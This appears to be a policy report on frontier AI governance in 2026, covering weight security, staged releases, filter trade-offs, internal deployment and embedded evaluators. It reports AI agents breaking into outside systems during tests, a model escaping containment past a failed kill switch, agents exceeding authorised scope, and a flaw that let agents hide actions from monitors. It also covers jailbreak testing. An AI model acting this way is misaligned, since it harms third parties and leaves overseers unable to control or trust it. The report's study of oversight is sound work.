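All the margins above assume that nobody steals the model. A thief who has the weights doesn't need an account, so checks on customers no longer matter. The filters run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer's lead then shrinks from months to the time the theft takes.

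Chip controls would still have some value if a rival stole a model, because the rival would need advanced chips to run it and many more to run thousands of copies at once. But running a model takes far less computing than training one, so a state with a modest supply of chips could use a stolen model it could not have built.

In 2024, RAND researchers set out the best-known scale for protecting model weights, which has five security levels. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders, and the fifth should stop the best-funded operations of the most capable states. The measures include keeping few copies of the weights, limiting the number of people who can access them, protecting them even while the model is running, and paying outsiders to try to steal them. The researchers thought developers would need help from national-security agencies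 to reach the fifth level.

Current rules set a lower standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers that sign it to protect their models at least against insiders and hackers who don't work for a state. This is a sensible minimum for a company worried about criminals, but it leaves out state hackers, the opponents that matter most in a contest between states. A government that restricts foreign customers but accepts this level of security has probably misdirected its effort.

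The June order did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have direct access to weights. The legal and practical cases for a deemed-export rule are both stronger for these employees than for customers. However, citizenship is a poor predictor of who will steal weights. A rule limiting access to the few people who need the weights, regardless of citizenship, would remove more of the risk and let foreign researchers keep working.

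### What foreign customers and allies lose

The June order applied to allies as well as rivals. As worded, it barred staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations and was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government. Foreign defenders would benefit from American partners' repairs to shared software, but they couldn't use the model on their own systems, such as a national health service's records or a local power company's controls.

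For ordinary customers, the damage came from having no warning. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was threatening its survival. Spencer Fane now advises companies to write contracts that say who pays if a government order makes a model unavailable, and to require suppliers to show that they can switch to another model. A company that uses AI to draft letters can switch fairly cheaply, but switching is much harder for one that has built its main product around a single model's abilities.

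The June order gave foreign customers another reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. At advertised prices, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 still does better on harder tasks, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Even so, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

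If many foreign customers chose such models, American limits on access would affect fewer people each year, and Chinese developers would have more income to spend on catching up. Rasser thinks a predictable review, open to challenge in court, would persuade allies to stay. He suggests that the United States and its allies first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. The first step would spare companies from repeating the same review in each country. But allies would still depend on American decisions unless the agreement also limited when Washington could cut them off.

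## Can a dangerous model be released in stages?

A developer that finds its own model dangerous can release it in stages rather than sell it to everyone at once or withhold it. It gives access to a few trusted users, tests the safeguards, and then admits larger groups. The aim is to let defenders repair their software before attackers get the same abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own documents, so it calls for some caution.

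### The procedure step by step

1. The developer measures the model's abilities against a capability threshold. It can fix the threshold in exact words beforehand, which makes it harder to move when a launch is due. Or it can leave room for expert judgement, which may pick up a skill that the people who wrote the tests never considered. Something has gone wrong if the company redraws the threshold as a model approaches it, or if users soon do things that the tests suggested the model couldn't do.
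2. It chooses safeguards. A broad filter misses fewer attacks, while a narrow one interrupts less honest work. The warning signs are a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request, and honest customers going back to an older model.
3. It admits vetted users. A few large organisations are easier to check, and one repair to widely used software can protect millions of people. A longer list reaches defenders who would otherwise have no help, but every addition is another account that someone could steal. A stolen or resold account is the obvious sign of failure. Another is a growing pile of flaws that nobody repairs.
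4. It watches how people use the model. If it keeps full records, it can spot an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. If it deletes them, it protects customers' secrets. The watching has failed if the company first hears of an attack from the victim.
5. It widens access, waits, or withdraws the model. Widening early helps more defenders before a rival releases something similar, while waiting leaves time for repairs. The company has widened too soon if misuse grows faster than the number of users. It has waited too long if an open-weight model catches up while small defenders are still outside.

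### What defenders found and fixed through Project Glasswing

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group, its Glasswing partners, on 7 April 2026 (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike among the launch partners, and about 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*.

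Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for misuse, to monitor these partners' exchanges without blocking them, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's safety documentation, in *Project Glasswing*. Blocking would have interfered with the partners' defensive work, since defenders' requests look much like attackers'.

By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

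Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical, and human experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Of those checked, about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The model was therefore better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

Repairs have gone much more slowly. The table compares the dashboard on 22 May, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with the version Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. It covers open-source flaws of every severity.

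| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some repair flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down its reports. The first reason should have mattered less by November, when the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May. But even if all 629 known patches had gone to that first batch, they would have repaired only 39% of it. Overload therefore looks like a large part of the explanation, though unannounced repairs could make the true figure higher. Some reports may also be mistaken, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the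 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's numbers are some evidence against that claim, although a team that changes models may also change its methods.

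Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses the complaint about trust. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. Outsiders still can't judge whether the flaw was real until then, and the dashboard doesn't include the 10,000 findings partners made in their own software.

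A less capable model may have led to more repairs. In about three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. They managed this mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Flaws had evidently become harder to fix than to find, so $4 million for open-source groups looks small beside $100 million of free model use.

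### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's next step was to let the public use a model of the same class. The names are easy to confuse:

| Model | First offered | Who could use it | Treatment of hacking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 partners, with about 150 more announced on 2 June | Monitored, not blocked |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public | Passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 |
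| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Partners that already had Mythos Preview | Cyber safeguards lifted |

Mythos Preview is the earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so comparing their raw abilities would be pointless. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still on. A single model can therefore be at different stages of release for different dangers.

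When Fable 5's classifiers detect distillation or a request about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. A weaker answer inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does, so a broad filter is easier to justify.

The filter is deliberately broad, and blocks what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. If a slightly unusual wording gets a request past the filter, that request will probably come from this margin and do no damage. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat this protection. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one before the launch, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the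 launch, the discovery of a much narrower jailbreak led to the government's export order.

Anthropic went ahead with this wider release before most of the repairs were done. Eighteen days earlier, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The release therefore relied on the filters to stop the public from using the model's hacking skills while the remaining flaws were open.

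### Why most of a filter's flags are wrong

Filters raise false alarms, as tests of models do, but the problem can be worse for filters because malicious requests can be much rarer than dangerous models. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter flags 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 flags is correct.

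Even if the filter wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 1,000, about ten flags out of eleven would still be mistaken.

Vetting users helps because it adds information that the request doesn't contain. A power company's security team and a criminal gang might ask for an attack program in the same words, and no filter can distinguish the two from the words alone. Suppose the AI company checks the identity and work of every user whose request is flagged, and this clears 95% of the harmless requests but also 5% of the malicious ones.

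| | Filter alone | Filter, then a check on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 99 | 94 |
| Malicious requests answered | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 500 |
| Blocks that are right | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 6 |

The company now allows about 9,500 more harmless requests and five more malicious ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an attack can do. It might be tolerable if the five extra attacks each steal a password, but not if they hit a power grid.

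The table also makes vetting look slightly better than it is, because it treats each request separately. If all 100 malicious requests came from one gang and the gang fooled the check, the model would answer all of them. Vetting makes fewer mistakes than a filter, but each mistake can be much larger, so the company has to keep monitoring people after it admits them.

A company learns more from watching an account over time than from judging one request. An ordinary customer who sends ten harmless requests has roughly a one in 9,000 chance of being flagged three or more times, if the flags are independent. An attacker who sends ten malicious requests is almost certain to be flagged at least three times. But a professional security tester would also set off the filter repeatedly, and the company can tell her from the attacker only if it knows who she is.

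Real filters involve the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the biosecurity group SecureBio's test of the biology safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI had roughly halved the misses but made false alarms almost five times as common. Most customers would see fewer false alarms, since the test's harmless requests were about biology.

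### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to the public but held back its most advanced hacking functions. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities, calls a model's cyber ability Critical if the model meets either of two conditions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them.
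- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at this level.

The best evidence came from long trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no hints. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that the test version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official version. Astra produced one in 12 more hours. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

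An outside test gave less clear results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one. This is some evidence that a company will apply its threshold even when test results are mixed, although the higher rating also advertises the model's power.

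Astra has several layers of safeguards. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would be too little protection. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore adds filters that check what the model is about to write, and reviews suspicious accounts afterwards. If a filter stopped 99% of the attempts that the model failed to refuse, fewer than one in 1,000 of all attempts would succeed. This calculation holds only if the layers fail for different reasons, and a clever jailbreak may get past several at once.

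OpenAI also varies the safeguards by user. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Vetted defenders get fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialised hacking models for authorised testing.

Astra does much more for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary users who asked it to write an attack proving that a flaw is real got a complete result 2.4% of the time, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue users. For authorised simulated attacks, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more dangerous requests, even with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, completed 95% of such requests in August.

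A Daybreak account is therefore worth stealing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes identity checks, limits on approved uses, monitoring and signed legal statements. From 1 September, individual users also needed a hardware security key, a small device that, unlike a password, a thief can't copy remotely. When Astra launched, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

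Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt other customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. OpenAI's monitoring also has gaps. For some requests sent by other companies' software, the system can't connect one request with the next or pause the work automatically, and OpenAI admits that a harmful action can occur before the monitor intervenes.

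Anthropic and OpenAI chose different policies on storing customer traffic. Anthropic requires 30-day storage of traffic from business customers who use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of that class, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data. OpenAI kept its existing promise to some customers to store nothing. A hospital might prefer OpenAI's policy to protect its patients' privacy, but Anthropic's should make slow, scattered attacks easier to detect.

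### Selected firms gain and small defenders wait

A company that chooses the first users also chooses who gets a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Glasswing partners, sell security products, and a smaller competitor without Mythos Preview had to do the same work with a weaker model. Some benefits also go only to the partner. For example, Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

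Repairs to shared software benefit everyone who installs the update, which is the best argument for giving large suppliers access first. A small hospital rarely writes its own software, so it may gain more from a repaired operating system than from its own access to Mythos. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it chose many suppliers, and estimated that an attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people.

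That test leaves out a local water company almost by definition. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number. A local company also has settings, passwords and old equipment that no supplier can fix for it. Fable 5 didn't fill this gap because its filter passed on many of the requests defenders would make.

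Anthropic planned a more regular way for security organisations to apply for access. Published criteria and a deadline for each answer would reduce the unfairness but not remove it. Because the government helps choose partners, a rejected firm may not know whether the company or an official turned it down, which makes published criteria more important. Small organisations could also share a security firm, so that only that firm would need vetting instead of hundreds of organisations. But a thief who broke into the firm's account could then reach all its customers.

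### Whether companies keep to their own thresholds

The company that sets the threshold also profits from crossing it. It may set the threshold too high to sell sooner or, as Schneier suspects Anthropic of doing, present a model as exceptionally dangerous for the publicity.

The record of 2026 is mixed, and the clearest broken promise was Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's level of danger, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under it, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the purpose was to avoid slowing development.

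The reasoning resembles the fourth camp's argument that a company can't slow down alone without falling behind. That argument is serious, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, which is when the new version removes it.

Six weeks later, however, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale, although a launch would presumably have earned a great deal. The dropped pledge concerned developing models rather than releasing them, so the two decisions don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a policy's text is a poor guide to what a company will do next, which may be more or less cautious than the text implies.

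Anthropic's standard for the wider release was also vague. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The final tests may well have finished in that week, but Anthropic had set no figure in advance, such as how many hours the safeguards must withstand expert attackers. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

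OpenAI followed its framework in one important respect by delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In the same month, it began to rewrite the framework as its models neared the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to do so, since rules written before the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical rating may need changing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as grounds for stronger safeguards throughout training.

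Outsiders still need a way to tell whether a company changed its rules to make them stricter or more convenient for itself. The company could evaluate its next model under both the old and new rules and publish both results. If the old rules would have delayed the launch and the new ones allow it, the company would have to explain the difference before anyone used the model. Neither company has promised to do this, and unless a law or contract required it, a company could drop such a promise the next time it rewrote its rules.

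## Does the danger begin at release or inside the developer?

The staged releases of Mythos and Astra dealt with finished models and the outsiders who could use them. Most product law also takes effect around the time of sale. A toy maker can build a dangerous prototype in its workshop, and toy safety rules hardly apply until the toy reaches a shop. This works well for toys because a prototype can hurt few people outside the workshop.

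A frontier model may pose risks before its release. To measure how well a model hacks, testers switch off its safeguards, so it may be more dangerous in the laboratory than once it is on sale. Developers also use models for their own work before or without releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Employees run models as agents that carry out long tasks on the company's own systems. Developers use each model to help build the next, so a fault could spread to a successor before any outsider has examined the first model.

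Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version comes too late for some of the worst risks, such as a model running without authorisation inside the company or tampering with the model that will replace it. Apollo adds that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that testing the model alone can't reveal this. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself and would gain from more of it, but its point about timing is sound.

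Existing rules cover internal deployment only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it complies with Californian and European law, covers models it has released, but covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Under the June executive order, the NSA may see a model before outside partners do, but the order gives the agency no say over how the developer uses the model in the meantime.

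### How much of the research AI already does

As AI does more research inside developers, more of its work happens before release rules apply. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. It had earlier said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The difference between the two figures suggests that AI can take over writing code much more easily than deciding what to try.

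On 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. A high figure can impress investors and support a company's case for regulation. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI's part in Anthropic's research is growing quickly, but they are poor evidence of exactly how large it is and a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

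### What happened in July 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on the 21st, came from the company's internal cybersecurity tests, in which its agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a research model that ran with reduced safeguards and was available only to OpenAI staff.

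OpenAI was slow to understand its part in the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials. It learned that its agents were responsible only when it found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the agents' behaviour to more than two months before the attack and reports OpenAI's conclusion that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

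On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models. It had searched 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found the incidents in six of them, as Tarre reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). Chan reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation, so the models' intentions are harder to judge than in OpenAI's case.

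These incidents are strong evidence against relying on release rules alone. If OpenAI had never offered its research model for sale, a rule triggered by release would never have applied to it. Tests required by law could add to the danger, since they too would run models with the safeguards off. The law should therefore also set rules for containing the models during these tests.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about released products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on OpenAI's public systems would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. The company has an obvious interest in that claim, but it is plausible because the tests deliberately reduced the protections applied to customers' requests. A criminal gang can misuse a released model even if nothing goes wrong inside the developer, so rules on internal deployment would have to add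 to release rules rather than replace them.

### What the pauses achieved

Pausing is the quickest response, because a company can do it without waiting for a law. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the pause included OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

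Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations after finding the three break-ins, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026). In a 31 August post, the company said it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Whether all the evaluations have restarted is unconfirmed.

OpenAI's next pause came after a research model in training reached the internet on 20 September from an environment that was supposed to be closed. A kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access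 over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access for now.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, about three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The pause apparently produced real repairs, but OpenAI decided when to pause, what would count as a sufficient fix and when to resume.

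Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has not confirmed a new release date. Shelving a release protects customers, but it doesn't restrict use of the model inside the company.

### Reporting incidents when nobody has noticed them

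The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's three break-ins until the company searched its records, because neither Anthropic nor two of the victims knew that anything had happened. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents, for example by regularly searching test records for contact with outside systems.

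A reporting rule should probably cover near misses too. If OpenAI had reported the first signs of this behaviour in May, other developers could have checked their own tests weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This is easier to see in hindsight, and requiring a report of every odd action would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. A sensible minimum would be to require a report whenever a model gets outside its permitted environment, whether or not it does harm.

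According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should identify the models, the conditions and the safeguards in use, and find out whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It should then look for the cause, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. METR admits that this could take weeks or months, so a first report would have to give basic facts and leave the causes for later.

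There are already many cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The first figure is a count of organisations and the second a count of incidents, and neither shows how serious a typical case was.

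### Safety cases before large training runs

Unlike reports, which come after something has gone wrong, a safety case would make the developer argue beforehand that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

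For AI, a developer could write one before a large training run as well as before release. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues. All of them concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
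2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has attempted subversion five times. If the monitors catch each attempt with 90% probability, independently of the others, the company is almost certain to see at least one. If the probability is only 30%, there is a 17% chance that the company sees none and wrongly reports a clean record. Detections may not be independent, because a model that finds one gap in the monitoring can use it repeatedly.

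A case written before training is also limited because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can describe the test environment, the monitors and the conditions for stopping, but can only predict how the model will behave. The developer would have to update the case as training goes on, and someone would need the power to stop the run if the evidence no longer supported the case.

Safety cases can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14, an official review found that its safety case had started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. A developer eager to begin a training run could easily write the same kind of document. OpenAI says its outside assessments will complement its own safety cases, which is a good arrangement if the assessors have enough access to prove a claim wrong.

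### Evaluators inside the companies

Less ambitious arrangements existed before Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

After the July attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in the agents' records. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. They had time to check the main events but not to search for anything OpenAI had missed.

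A separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August is better evidence of what embedding can achieve. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. The public has seen only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

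By late November both companies had named evaluators for longer work. A dash in the table means no confirmed detail.

| Evaluator | Developer | Size and length | Subject | Main limit or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves the staff they may interview |
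| METR | OpenAI | — | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; a further review of monitoring | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | — | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks and safety practices, with employee-level access | Few people for the amount of material |
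| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | — | Training, development and deployment | Anthropic pays, and the two have a joint business group |

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones makes similar complaints in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

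OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the July investigators and was one of three safety employees it later fired. He considers the September promise an "overpromise" that the company is quietly withdrawing. He seems to be right about the access under the published terms, whatever OpenAI intends to do later.

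The publication terms are better than critics suggest, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

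Anthropic has promised broader access, but its choice of Accenture raises doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is more independent, but one security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compares them unfavourably with the large resident teams that examine banks.

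### The cost in speed and secrets

Some developers and supporters of light regulation object to any inspection before release. Most experiments never become products, so examining them could delay much harmless work. CNA reports that companies also fear evaluators will take their methods to rivals. This fear is reasonable because METR, for example, works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its researchers can't forget what they learned at one company when they work at the other.

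The delays have been short so far. If American developers lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, OpenAI's 11-day pause took 3% to 6% of that lead. Evaluators can often work while training continues, and the July pilot found flaws that OpenAI wanted to repair anyway. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in Global Security Mag that a model going rogue is itself a business risk.

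This reply works best for evaluators who only observe. If they could hold up a training run until they were satisfied, each dispute might delay it by weeks. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. A reasonable compromise would let evaluators refer only serious and specific risks to an official with the power to stop work, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for imminent catastrophes.

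Secrets are easier to protect. In the July pilot, the researchers were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI's new arrangements include a secure workspace and cooling-off periods, which can limit moves to a rival. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much less so for evidence that a model misled its developers.

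### Incident data that would settle the question

Anthropic's review is unusually useful because it gives the number of runs as well as incidents. Six of 141,006 runs involved incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer could expect about 43 such runs in a million similar tests. But the rate applies only to hacking exercises like these and can't be used to estimate the risk from an agent that spends the day correcting ordinary code.

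To compare the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's tests with the rate in released products, a company would have to search customers' use as carefully as Anthropic searched its tests. If it found no incidents in N independent runs, the true rate would very probably be below 3/N. It would need about 700,000 comparable runs without an incident to show that released models break into outside systems at less than a tenth of the rate in Anthropic's tests. Large developers have far more runs than that to examine, but customers' privacy and promises not to store their data would make the search harder.

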